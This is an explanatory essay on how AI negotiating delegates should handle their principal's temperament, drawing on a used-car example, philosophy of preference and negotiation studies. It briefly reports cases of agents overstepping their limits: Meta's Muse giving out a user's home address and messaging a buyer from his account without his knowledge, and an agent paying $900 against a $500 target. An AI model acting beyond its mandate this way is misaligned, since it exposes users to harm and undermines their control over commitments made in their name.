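# Should an AI delegate copy its principal's temperament or correct for it?

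## What it means for an AI to bargain in someone's name

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates for a person, called the principal, and can commit that person to a deal. The other side, human or machine, is the counterpart. Delegates reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026, which raised the question of how they should treat the principal's temperament, meaning a person's stable way of behaving in conflict. Some people push hard, while others give way early or put off negotiating for weeks. Someone has to decide whether the delegate should bargain as the principal would have, or in some other way that serves the principal better. Lawyers, brokers and guardians have long faced versions of the same choice.

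### Delegates, advisers, coaches and mediators

*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes two ways an AI agent can help someone in a market. It can carry out the whole task, which the paper calls the direct approach, or help the user do the task better, which is the advisory approach. An adviser may propose an offer or draft a reply, but the person still deals with the other side. A coach tries to change how the person bargains, for example by letting a nervous buyer rehearse asking for a discount. A mediator helps two sides agree and represents neither.

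One product can play several of these roles in a week. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who uses Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta. Muse noticed that some shirts Lindsey had bought were now on sale for less. Lindsey asked the shop to match the price, and it refused. Acting as an adviser, Muse then suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, Lindsey sent it, and the shop refunded $54.11. Muse later acted as a delegate, making phone calls itself to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saves Lindsey about $500 a year.

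When an AI only advises, the principal still does the negotiating, so the principal's temperament affects the negotiation whether or not anyone wants it to. A shy buyer can read "offer $19,000" on a screen and still be unable to say it to a stranger. When an AI negotiates as a delegate, the principal's temperament plays a part only if the developer, the user or the model's training introduces it, and leaving it out is also a decision.

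### What people delegate in late 2026

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. In an announcement quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta told users that Muse could "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent in the first month and a half, according to Meta figures reported by NPR in December. Meta says shopping is the most common use. OpenAI sells a rival line of always-on agents called dots. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users.

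How much authority people hand over is less clear. Surveys that NPR cites show shoppers growing more comfortable with agents but still preferring to complete the final purchase themselves. Muse is similarly limited. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, a separate system called Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential. An agent that haggles and then waits for approval is a little short of a full delegate, but the question of its manner still arises because the counterpart has been through the whole conversation by the time the principal approves the price.

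The safeguard has also failed. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew none of this at the time. Most of the coverage concerned privacy, but Robb also complained that the tone seemed almost like teasing the buyer. A buyer who reads messages from Robb's account will attribute their tone to Robb. The principal can also bear the financial consequences. NPR notes that Wells Fargo changed its terms so that customers who give an AI agent their login details are solely responsible for what it does.

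According to Shahidi and colleagues, people accept such risks for the same reasons they have always used intermediaries: the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the task, or the principal wants to stay anonymous. They add that demand for agents is derived, meaning that people want the result and take no pleasure in watching the agent work. That is probably right about comparing the prices of gas grills, but someone who dreads arguments also values not having to take part in one, which complicates any account of what a delegate is for.

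### What there is to bargain over

Suppose a buyer is negotiating for a used car. The buyer could get an equivalent car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade the car in for $18,000. These are their outside options, what each gets if they make no deal. The buyer should refuse any price above $22,000 and the seller any price below $18,000, so both are better off with a deal at any price in between. Their combined gain from a deal, compared with their outside options, is called the surplus. Here it is $4,000.

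If the price is *p*, the buyer gains 22,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 18,000. The two gains add up to $4,000 whatever *p* is. At $20,000 the parties split the surplus evenly; at $21,500 the buyer gains $500 and the seller $3,500. Negotiation researchers call this division of a fixed sum distributive bargaining. Each extra dollar for one side comes from the other, and both lose only if they fail to make a deal and forgo the whole $4,000.

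In practice neither side knows the other's outside option. The buyer cannot see the trade-in quote, and the seller may have told a friend that the car will go for $21,000 at the least. Each has to guess from what the other says, how fast the other concedes and how ready the other seems to leave. Temperament has its effect through these signals. (Used cars are also on the list of markets where Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first, because one side knows so much more than the other.)

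Adding a second issue can increase the surplus. Suppose the seller owns winter tyres that fit the car. The seller could get $200 for them second-hand, while the buyer would have to pay a shop $600. Including the tyres raises the surplus from $4,000 to $4,400, and if the buyer pays $400 extra for them, each side is $200 better off. This is integrative bargaining, in which the parties gain by exchanging things they value differently. It depends on someone mentioning the tyres, and a buyer who wants the conversation over, or who regards every friendly question as a sign of weakness, may never ask.

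A delegate also needs to know more about its principal when a negotiation covers more issues. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a house seller, who mostly cares about price and speed, with a house buyer, who may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. The car buyer is more like the house seller, so the car is a fairly easy case.

Suppose Ana, who avoids conflict, and Ben, who is combative, both want this car. In separate scenarios, each sends a delegate to bargain with the same seller. Each delegate has a mandate, which records the principal's goals, limits and permitted manner. Ana and Ben both instruct their delegates to buy the car for less than $22,000, and neither specifies a manner. Any difference in how the two delegates behave must therefore come from something other than the instructions.

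### Warmth and dominance

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes negotiators on two scales, warmth and dominance, rather than on a single line from "avoids conflict" to "combative." The scales come from the interpersonal circumplex, a framework that personality psychologists have used for decades to describe how people relate to one another. Warmth is how much a negotiator attends to and values the counterpart and the relationship. Dominance is how much the negotiator advances their own interests and positions. Both scales are continuous, and researchers can measure each independently.

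Warmth and dominance are independent dimensions in the circumplex, so a negotiator can be high in both, though people often behave as if being pleasant meant making concessions. A buyer can sincerely tell the seller that the car is beautifully kept and still hold at $19,500. Much of negotiation theory recommends this combination, under headings such as empathy with assertiveness, or being soft on the people and hard on the problem. Vaccaro and Curhan observe that few people achieve it and that those who do find it hard to keep up. They argue that an AI agent has less trouble because a hostile counterpart does not wear it down and it carries nothing over from the last argument.

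On scales from 0 to 100, Ana might sit at 70 for warmth and 15 for dominance, and Ben at 20 and 90. Ana's warmth is separate from her avoidance of conflict. Another person who avoids conflict might be cold, and stop answering messages when the seller pushes back. The figures are rough, and Vaccaro and Curhan warn against reading much into such numbers. A step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, and the same setting may produce different behaviour in different AI models. An agent can also act warmly without having any inner disposition like a warm person's.

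They also separate three results that a negotiator's manner might improve: the value the negotiator claims, the joint value the two sides create, and the counterpart's subjective value, which is roughly how the other side feels about the negotiation afterwards. The same manner can do well on one of these and badly on another. With the car, the three results are the buyer's share of the $4,000, whether the tyres come up, and what the seller thinks of Ana or Ben after the sale.

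All of this describes how the delegate treats the counterpart, but it can treat its principal differently. Ben may want an assistant that is patient and deferential with him and merciless with sellers. Ana may need hers to ask her blunt questions before it starts, such as whether $22,000 is really her limit or just the first number that came to mind.

The best-known experiment on matching AI personalities to people concerns only this manner towards the user. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, since published in *PNAS*, randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make display ads for a think tank. A prompt gave each agent a high or low level of each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The pairs produced 7,266 ads, which a separate group of 1,168 people rated. Pairing extraverted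 people with conscientious agents had the worst effect, lowering ratings by 0.39 standard deviations, followed by pairing conscientious people with agreeable agents, which lowered them by 0.29. Neither similarity nor difference between the partners explained which pairings worked. In the three worst pairings, the agents took direction slightly more and questioned their partners slightly less, which may be part of the reason. Ju and Aral collected the data in October 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and they caution that the specific effects may not carry over to other models or tasks. The agents had no counterpart to bargain with, so the study does not show how Ana's delegate should talk to a seller.

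### Three policies

Suppose the seller asks $21,500.

Under *mirroring*, the delegate bargains as its principal would have in person. Ana's delegate thanks the seller for the photographs and asks whether there is any room in the price. It doesn't ask about the tyres, because Ana would have thought that greedy. It accepts $21,200 as soon as the seller offers it, so she keeps $800 of the $4,000.

Ben's delegate opens at $17,000, calls the asking price a joke and gives the seller an hour to answer. Ben gains $3,500 if the seller gives in at $18,500, but nothing if the seller stops replying and Ben has to buy from the dealer for $22,000. An even split would gain him a certain $2,000, so the gamble gains Ben more on average only if the seller walks away less than about 43 percent of the time.

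Mirroring is hard to define because, as Vaccaro and Curhan point out, human negotiators change how they bargain with fatigue, emotion and the behaviour of the other side. If a rude seller would have flustered Ana into paying the full $21,500, a faithful copy ought to pay it too. A delegate that copies her courtesy but not her panic has already started to improve on her. How much of a person's manner, if any, carries over to a delegate is an empirical question, and Anthropic's market experiments offer some evidence on it.

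A *correcting* delegate departs from its principal's usual manner to serve the principal's reflective interest, which is what they would want from the negotiation if they were informed, calm and free of the strain of taking part. Ana's delegate is as courteous as Ana, but it opens at $18,800, does not rush to fill a silence, and asks about the tyres. It might settle on $20,000 for the car. Ben's delegate keeps the low opening but drops the insults, and does not walk out while the price on offer still beats the dealer's.

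On the circumplex, Ana's delegate raises her dominance and leaves her warmth unchanged, while Ben's does roughly the reverse. If dominance and warmth were a single scale, correcting for Ana's temperament would mean making her delegate act more like Ben.

The sketch assumes that Ana, thinking calmly, wants the $1,200 that separates the two prices. But she may think $21,200 is a fair price for a well-kept car, and dislike having the seller squeezed in her name. Ben might pay a few hundred dollars for the satisfaction of not being polite. If so, a delegate that pursues the money is treating their preferences as mistakes.

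The last policy is *one standard manner for everyone*. The developer picks a way of bargaining, say friendly and fairly firm, and every user gets it. Ana's delegate opens at $19,000 with a civil explanation and concedes slowly. Ben's delegate sends much the same messages and, chance aside, ends up at much the same price. Users still differ in the limits in their mandates and in their outside options.

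For Ana, the standard manner could look just like correcting, since it is firmer than she is and saves her money. The two differ when the principal has an unusual reason. If the seller is Ana's neighbour, recently out of work, and Ana would like to be generous, a correcting delegate has to find that out before it can serve her reflective interest, while a standard one opens at $19,000 regardless.

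## Telling a trait from a preference and from a considered interest

Suppose Ana buys the used car herself and pays $21,000, although the seller would have taken less. At least five reasons could explain the poor price. Whether a reason would also justify a delegate in bargaining softly for her depends largely on whether it still holds when someone else negotiates.

### Five reasons for accepting a poor price

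Ana may value the seller's goodwill, perhaps because she expects to ring next month with a question about the gearbox, or because she dislikes leaving a stranger feeling squeezed. This reason still applies when she delegates, because the delegate bargains in her name and the seller would direct any resentment at her. According to research summarised by PsyPost, people who leave a negotiation satisfied are often readier to deal with the same person again, and repeat business tends to bring in more than a single aggressive deal. But Ana will probably never buy another car from this seller, so she values goodwill mostly because of how she wants to treat people.

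Ana may find confrontation painful. The pain comes from taking part, so most of it goes away when a delegate takes part instead. Some may remain, because she might dread reading the transcript and she still has to meet the seller to collect the car.

Ana may misjudge how far the seller would move. If she wrongly believes that the seller will refuse anything below $21,000, paying $21,000 is sensible given that belief. Delegation won't necessarily correct it. The delegate will act on the same mistake if Ana's mandate says "offer $21,000, she won't take less," but it can test the seller's limit if the mandate states only Ana's own.

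She may lack skill, for example not knowing how to open a negotiation or what to reply when a seller calls a price final. This stops mattering once a competent delegate takes over, unless the delegate copies her so closely that it reproduces her clumsiness.

Or Ana may think that hard bargaining is wrong. This reason applies fully to a delegate, since having someone else do what you consider wrong is hardly better than doing it yourself. If she objects to inventing a rival offer, her objection covers anyone who speaks for her, but if she finds haggling undignified, she may only mind doing it herself. A moral objection also can't be offset by a better price, so if she thinks bluffing is dishonest, the delegate can't make up for a bluff by saving her another $400.

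Her manner may also have little to do with the price, because the seller may have started with a worse offer to her than to other buyers. In *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do*, Tadjfar and Wang (2025) found that, among MIT graduates, women negotiated job offers as often and as successfully as men. They still received lower initial offers than men in the same occupation at the same employer, entirely because of smaller signing bonuses and equity.

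### Strain and goodwill in figures

Suppose Ana's bargaining can be soft, firm or hard, saving her $1,000, $2,000 or $2,400 compared with the dealer's price of $22,000. The strain column in the table gives what she would pay to avoid the discomfort of doing the bargaining herself. The goodwill column gives the financial loss that would matter to her as much as the seller's ill feeling.

| Manner | Money saved | Strain | Lost goodwill | Net benefit in person | Net benefit through a delegate |
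|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Firm | $2,000 | $1,200 | $300 | $500 | $1,700 |
| Hard | $2,400 | $2,000 | $900 | −$500 | $1,500 |

Ana does best with soft bargaining when she negotiates in person, so giving way is not a mistake. A delegate spares her the strain of negotiating, which makes firm bargaining best. A delegate that copied her would leave her $700 worse off than a firm one. A delegate that considered only the money would bargain hard and leave her $200 worse off than a firm one, because she would still care about the seller.

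The answer changes if Ana still feels enough of the strain when a delegate bargains for her. Let *k* be the share she still feels. Firm bargaining is worth 1,700 − 1,200*k*, against 1,000 for soft, so firm bargaining is better only if *k* is below about 58 percent. For someone who lies awake over what the delegate might be writing, *k* could well be higher.

The best bargaining style doesn't depend much on the exact goodwill figures. If we multiply all of them by a factor *w*, soft bargaining through a delegate is worth 1,000, firm 2,000 − 300*w* and hard 2,400 − 900*w*. Hard bargaining is best only if *w* is below two thirds, and soft only if it is above 3⅓. Firm bargaining is best between those values, so a rough estimate would often be enough, whatever method a developer uses to value goodwill.

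A more serious difficulty is that an observer cannot tell from Ana's behaviour which column it comes from. Suppose another buyer, Clara, feels no strain but cares far more than Ana about how sellers feel. For Clara the three manners cost $0, $1,500 and $2,900 in lost goodwill. Her net benefits in person are $1,000, $500 and −$500, the same as Ana's, and she bargains just as softly. But using a delegate removes no strain for Clara, so soft bargaining remains best for her. An AI that learned only from records of how the two women buy cars would treat them alike and be wrong about one of them.

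### What a person would want on reflection

Strain and lack of skill are facts about Ana that she may or may not want a delegate to reproduce. Philosophers have several accounts of why some of a person's wants have more authority than others.

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as end an awkward phone call, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, while the other is glad to have the craving. If Ana wishes her dread didn't determine what she pays, she resembles the reluctant addict, and a firmer delegate gives her something she wants. If she is content to be someone who doesn't haggle, a delegate that haggles overrides something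 she endorses.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, and that being about other desires does not make them more truly the person's own. Frankfurt later answered that a desire is the person's own when she identifies with it wholeheartedly, meaning that she is satisfied with it and has no urge to reconsider it. This answer helps when Ana has a settled view of herself, but it helps less if she wishes to be tougher because she has heard all her life that she ought to be.

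Ideal-adviser theories appeal to the judgment of someone better placed than Ana. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed roughly that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. Elsewhere he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A better-informed Lonnie, who need not be thirsty himself, would want the real one to want clear fluids, because milk is hard to digest when dehydrated.

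On Railton's account, an adviser can be calm and still take Ana's fear seriously. A calm adviser who knows the figures in the table would tell her to be soft if she has to bargain in person, but would recommend firm bargaining if she has a delegate. A delegate that copies how she bargains in person is following advice that is good only when she bargains herself.

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) similarly argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do in their actual circumstances if they were fully rational. Smith adds that fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, the right instructions for Ana's delegate and for Ben's could differ only because their circumstances differ. Smith lets a person's tastes count among those circumstances, so a difference in taste could still justify different instructions. Railton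 ties the adviser to one particular person's motives, so his account doesn't require fully rational people to agree.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned why anyone should defer to such an adviser. Taking in all that information would change a person's character, and the original person might have no reason to adopt the changed person's wishes. Ana's dread of confrontation and her concern for sellers could have the same source. A version of her who felt no strain might also notice less about the seller, and advise her to take the extra $400.

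In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that full information is possible. To compare different lives properly, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. If the adviser lived through them one after another, memories of the earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt. If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next, it is unclear who could compare them.

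Both objections are stronger against theories about a whole life than against a theory about buying a car. Ana's adviser needs to know the seller's likely limit, the price of tyres and how Ana will feel on Sunday evening, and learning these things doesn't require a new personality. If Ana has never had anyone bargain firmly for her, she can try it first on something cheap. Rosati's objection remains a problem for reflective interest, because calming a person down might also remove some of their sympathy. The delegate should therefore use Ana's actual attitude to the seller.

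Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a broader objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes each person's psychology distorts the wishes of a perfectly rational inner agent, and that nobody has explained where this agent's preferences come from.

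They imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, but with the same feelings. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for Joe's health and how much Joe would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner can take whatever is in front, just as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning, and there is no hidden preference for the cafeteria manager to discover.

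Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Ana's answers about the seller could likewise depend on how a delegate words the question. She might refuse to "squeeze another $1,000 out of" the seller and also refuse to "pay $1,000 extra to keep things friendly", and she may have no deeper preference that determines which answer is the real one.

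A defender of correcting can accept much of this, because correcting a mistake doesn't require a complete set of purified preferences. Infante and colleagues grant that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as choosing the more expensive of two tariffs for identical energy. Ana's false belief about the seller's limit is that kind of mistake, since she would rather pay less if the seller would be equally happy either way. How much money she would give up for the sake of the seller's feelings is more like the choice between the cake and the fruit. A delegate can correct the belief and remove the strain without any theory of the real Ana, but on goodwill it may have to ask her and accept that her answer partly depends on how the question is worded. The economists' dispute is also narrower than it first appeared. In *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one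 of the people they had criticised, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

### What happens when people have to negotiate

Someone who avoids negotiating isn't necessarily losing money by it. *Knowing When to Ask* (Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund, 2018) tested this for women, whom popular advice often urges to negotiate more. Gender is a poor stand-in for temperament, and plenty of women bargain like Ben. But there is more research on why women hold back than on why anxious people do, and some of the reasons researchers have found could apply to anyone.

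At Stanford, 292 students played workers or firms. Each pair had a joint sum to divide, and a computer suggested a wage for the worker. In one version, the worker could accept the suggested wage or negotiate in a three-minute anonymous text chat. In the other, every worker had to negotiate. If a pair failed to agree, the worker received the suggested wage and both sides lost $5. Workers knew what they had contributed and what they would get without a deal.

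When women had the choice, they entered 66 percent of the negotiations. Of these, 74 percent raised their pay above the suggested wage and 13 percent lowered it, for an average gain of $1.45. These figures don't show that women should negotiate every time. Women who had to do so gained no more often, and 33 percent of all their rounds ended in a loss, compared with 9 percent for women who had the choice. Many of the extra losses came from workers who agreed to less than the computer had suggested. Failed talks did not cause the increase, since pairs failed to agree slightly less often.

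The women had mostly chosen well which negotiations to avoid. They entered 88 percent of them when the suggested wage was below what they had contributed, which gave them a good argument for more, and 44 percent when it was equal or higher. Men behaved much the same way. They entered 74 percent of negotiations when they had a choice, and when they had none, their losses rose from 14 to 25 percent but their gains did not increase. Exley and colleagues repeated the experiment with 398 people in Pittsburgh and again found that compulsory negotiation increased women's losses but not their gains. This time the fall in women's average earnings was also clearly significant.

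This is good evidence that avoidance can be informed, at least when people know their outside option and what they contribute. Ana doesn't know the seller's outside option and may be unsure what the car is worth. Exley and colleagues accept that women who undervalue their own contribution may avoid profitable negotiations. A more important limit for delegates is that the women who had to negotiate did so themselves, with their own skill and under their own strain. At Stanford, women who bargained better in the easy rounds were also more likely to enter the difficult ones, which suggests that they were judging their own ability. A delegate's ability would differ from Ana's, so a judgement that was right when she negotiated in person may be wrong when a delegate negotiates for her.

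Outsiders were much worse at deciding for the workers. Exley and colleagues gave 399 people online the chance to pay 25 cents, half of a 50-cent bonus, to stop a stranger from opting out of a similar negotiation. These people didn't know the worker's preferences or the suggested wage. About 55 percent paid when the worker was a woman, compared with about 32 percent when the worker was a man. Workers in that setting did worse when they couldn't opt out, so the intervention lowered their earnings, and women lost twice as much as men. A developer that makes every user's delegate press harder is in a similar position to these outsiders, though its delegate may be a better negotiator than the user.

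The same study also asked participants whether women should negotiate their salaries more often, and paid a bonus for giving the most common answer. Ninety-four percent said yes, compared with about 70 percent for men. If Ana tells her delegate that she wishes she were tougher, she may be repeating what others expect of women. Her wish would still be a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, but she might drop it if she saw the Stanford results.

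### Bargaining for someone else

If Ana holds back because she lacks skill, she should do no better when she bargains for a friend. Bowles, Babcock and McGinn (2005), in *Constraints and Triggers*, found that bargaining for someone else instead of oneself changed women's results more than men's. Pradel, Bowles and McGinn give the figures in *When Does Gender Matter in Negotiation?*, a newsletter article from the same year. The researchers asked executives to negotiate pay for an internal candidate for a management job. Half played the candidate and half the candidate's mentor. Women secured 18 percent more as the mentor than as the candidate. In both roles, men secured about as much as women playing the candidate.

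The women had reported salary expectations similar to the men's beforehand, so they had not felt entitled to less. Lack of skill cannot explain the difference either, since women did better when they represented someone else. Something about asking for themselves held them back. Pradel and colleagues suggest that responsibility for another person energised them.

How people negotiate also depends on how much they know about what to expect. Bowles and colleagues found that the effect of role shrank when participants had a clearer idea of the economic limits of the negotiation. Pradel and colleagues report a similar pattern in MBA graduates' starting salaries. Men and women negotiated equal salaries in industries with clear pay standards, which hired 70 percent of the graduates, but men negotiated $10,000 more than women on average in industries without them. Some of what looks like Ana's temperament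 may therefore disappear once she has seen what similar cars sell for.

The contrast between bargaining for oneself and for others is less secure than it seemed in 2005. *Explaining gender differences in negotiation* (Mazei, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports a close replication of an influential 2010 experiment in which women asked for less than men when negotiating their own salary but not when negotiating a friend's. Its 517 participants bargained with a scripted counterpart for up to five rounds. Among those who passed comprehension checks, women's first requests for themselves averaged about $54,500 and men's $58,100. For a friend, the averages were $53,400 and $56,600, a gap nearly as large. Women expected others to judge them badly at lower salary requests than men did, which helped explain why they asked for less.

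That task differed from the executives' exercise, so the result doesn't refute the 18 percent figure. But it makes it risky to assume that a person stops worrying about others' opinions when she stops bargaining for herself. An AI has no reputation of its own to worry about, but its principal may write worry about her own reputation into the mandate.

### Whether backlash reaches the person who sends an AI

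The worry may also be justified. Women can be penalized for being assertive, a trait that others expect and accept more readily in men. Researchers call this backlash. *Likeability v. Competence* (Schneider, Tinsley and colleagues, 2010) describes a double bind in which people see professional women as either likeable but incompetent or competent but unlikeable. ScienceBlog reports a study of more than 2,500 people, 35 percent of them women, in the same 30-minute job-offer exercise. Men and women did about equally well from a weak position, but men did better from a strong one. The researchers explained that women with good alternatives were penalized for seeming too assertive. If Ana expects that penalty, her softness is partly a sound reading of the seller and has little to do with her temperament.

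Some of the disadvantage doesn't depend on how a person bargains. *Psychological Perspectives on Gender in Negotiation* (Bowles, 2012) describes a field study in which trained buyers followed the same bargaining script in 306 negotiations at 153 new-car dealerships. Dealers offered lower prices to men than to women and to white buyers than to Black buyers. Ana could bargain exactly like Ben and still start from a higher price.

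Whether a delegate would shield Ana depends on what the seller knows and whom the seller blames. If messages go out from her own account with no sign of an AI, as Muse's did from Matt Robb's, the seller will attribute a blunt refusal to her. If the seller knows that an AI wrote it, the seller may see the bluntness as the product's usual manner, especially if every user's delegate bargains the same way. If users can choose a hard setting, the seller may conclude that Ana chose it. A delegate that conceals her name until the parties agree would remove the cue, although the seller will eventually meet her to hand over the car keys.

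The closest experiments involve people who face an AI-assisted opponent. Bahmani (2026), in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, told some negotiators that the other side had used AI to train or to get help. In a laboratory study people negotiated with each other, and in a larger online study they negotiated with AI systems that they took for humans. Women tended to do worse when they knew about the AI, while men's results stayed about the same. The support was mixed, and neither proposed explanation, a threat to women's confidence or to men's sense of masculinity, was supported. The results suggest that a female seller might do worse if she learns that Ana has sent an AI delegate, but they leave open whether she would punish Ana for the delegate's assertiveness.

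Human agents have shown the opposite problem. In an experiment Bowles describes, they bargained more contentiously when a male principal was watching and more cooperatively when a female principal was. They were using a stereotype to guess what their principals wanted. An AI delegate that inferred Ana's preferred manner from her first name would make the same error, and people could easily mistake it for personalisation.

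### What Ben's aggression consists of

Ben's low opening, insults and ultimatum may come partly from strategy, partly from anger and partly from a wish to beat the seller. Delegation affects each of these differently, much as it does Ana's reasons.

Strategy is the easiest part to identify, because Ben should give it up when it doesn't work. If he threatens to leave only because he thinks threats lower prices, evidence that sellers tend to walk away should change his mind. His belief about sellers can be as wrong as Ana's, and a delegate that treats that belief as a preference will repeat the mistake.

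Anger depends much more on who does the talking. Suppose that hard but civil bargaining saves Ben $2,400 on average, while hard bargaining with insults saves him $1,900 because some sellers stop replying. Staying civil takes an effort that Ben would pay $700 to avoid. In person, civil bargaining is therefore worth only $1,700 to him, so he insults people. If a delegate bargains for him, staying civil takes him no effort and he gets the full $2,400. A delegate spares Ana the strain of speaking up and Ben the strain of holding back, but they still shouldn't get the same one. Hard bargaining suits Ben because he places no value on the seller's goodwill, while Ana does best with firm bargaining.

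Smith's *Internal Reasons* (1995) uses an example of Watson's that fits Ben rather well. A squash player, humiliated by a defeat, wants to hit the winner in the face with the racquet. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands, but the real player would lose control at close range and so should smile and leave at once. Similarly, Ben may be wise to make one offer and go home when he bargains in person. A delegate can do the equivalent of shaking hands for him because it isn't angry.

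The wish to win is harder to detect. Pradel and colleagues cite experiments in which men improved their performance when pay depended on doing better than others. Mazei et al. (2022) cite evidence that men who worry that they don't seem "man enough" become especially competitive in negotiations. A man who haggles to quiet that worry might not endorse doing so on reflection, whereas another might simply enjoy winning.

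Haggling over one price doesn't show whether a buyer wants to win or wants money. Suppose Ben gains *x* dollars, the seller gains *y*, and each dollar of lead over the seller is worth *b* dollars to Ben, so his total satisfaction is *x* + *b*(*x* − *y*). With a fixed surplus of $4,000, every dollar off the price increases both his gain and his lead, so he pushes for a lower price whatever *b* is. The two motives can lead to different choices when Ben would gain from a deal but the seller would gain more. If the seller won't go below $21,500, a deal gives Ben $500 and the seller $3,500. If Ben cares only about money, he accepts. If *b* is above one sixth, he buys from the dealer for $22,000 instead, even though that costs him $500 more.

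The winter tyres, worth $200 to the seller and $600 to Ben, provide an easier test. At a price of $590, Ben gains $10 and the seller gains $390. If Ben understands this and still refuses, he probably cares about the seller's gain as well as his own. He might be objecting to an unfair split, so it would help to know whether he also refuses equal splits when he could get more by holding out.

An AI delegate can satisfy Ben's wish to win if he only wants the seller to lose. If he wants to beat the seller himself, the delegate's victory gives him the money but little of the satisfaction, and he may prefer to make the phone call.

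## Whether differences between people survive delegation

Some people consistently get better results than others when they bargain in person, although personality tests are poor at predicting who will do well. In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues, 2008), each participant bargained with several partners, which let the researchers separate what a person brings to every negotiation from what depends on the particular meeting. Individual differences explained 46 percent of the variation in economic results and 19 percent of the variation in how people felt afterwards. The researchers found only a few traits linked to better results: positive beliefs about negotiating, positive emotion and concern for one's own outcome.

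Agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to Ana's temperament, costs money in some negotiations but not in others. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, found that agreeable people and extraverts did worse at dividing a fixed sum when they began with low aspirations. In integrative bargaining, agreeableness did no harm and cognitive ability helped. So Ana's agreeableness should cost her most if she is haggling only over the car's price and has no ambitious target.

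Some people give way more from anxiety than from agreeableness. In *Negotiators Who Give Too Much*, Amanatullah, Morris and Curhan (2008) studied unmitigated communion, a tendency to put other people's needs first and neglect one's own. People high in this trait made concessions to avoid straining the relationship, and the pattern appeared even among successful business executives. When there were several issues to trade, pairs of such people were pleased with the relationship but created less value together. If Ana and the seller are both like this, they may get on well without either of them mentioning the winter tyres.

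### How temperament can reach a delegate

An AI delegate has no friendship with the seller to protect, but it works from what its principal gives it, most obviously explicit requests about style. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's employees. One participant, Mark, wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Brian told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Rowan asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character throughout.

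People also show their temperament in the prices they name. Ben might say he won't go above $19,000 when he would pay $21,900, while Ana might give her true limit. A delegate given only each person's stated limit would bargain differently for Ben than for Ana, even if its manner were the same. This assumes that the delegate respects the number it is given, but Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user had hoped to spend $500.

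People can unintentionally convey their temperament to an AI delegate through their wording. A hesitant principal might write, "Could you see whether she might consider a little less?", while a blunt one might write, "Get this price down." Both want a lower price, but a language model may adopt the tone of the instruction it receives.

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has still more information about its principal. *Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Alex Imas, lists a person's history with a model as one influence on the model's output. Years of apologetic emails might lead Ana's delegate to apologise to the seller. The experiments described below gave agents only written instructions or the results of a short interview, so they can't show how strong this influence is.

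### One car and hundreds of authors

In *Agentic Interactions*, which first appeared in late 2025, Imas, Lee and Misra measured how much of a person comes through in written instructions. In a task nearly identical to Ana's, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. Both sides had the same outside options as in Ana's case, so they again had $4,000 to divide.

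Each participant wrote instructions for both roles. The researchers asked for a "strategic playbook" that would work in various situations, and showed participants good and bad examples. According to Bronevetsky, the bad examples only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while the good ones explained a strategy and its goals. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their final instructions.

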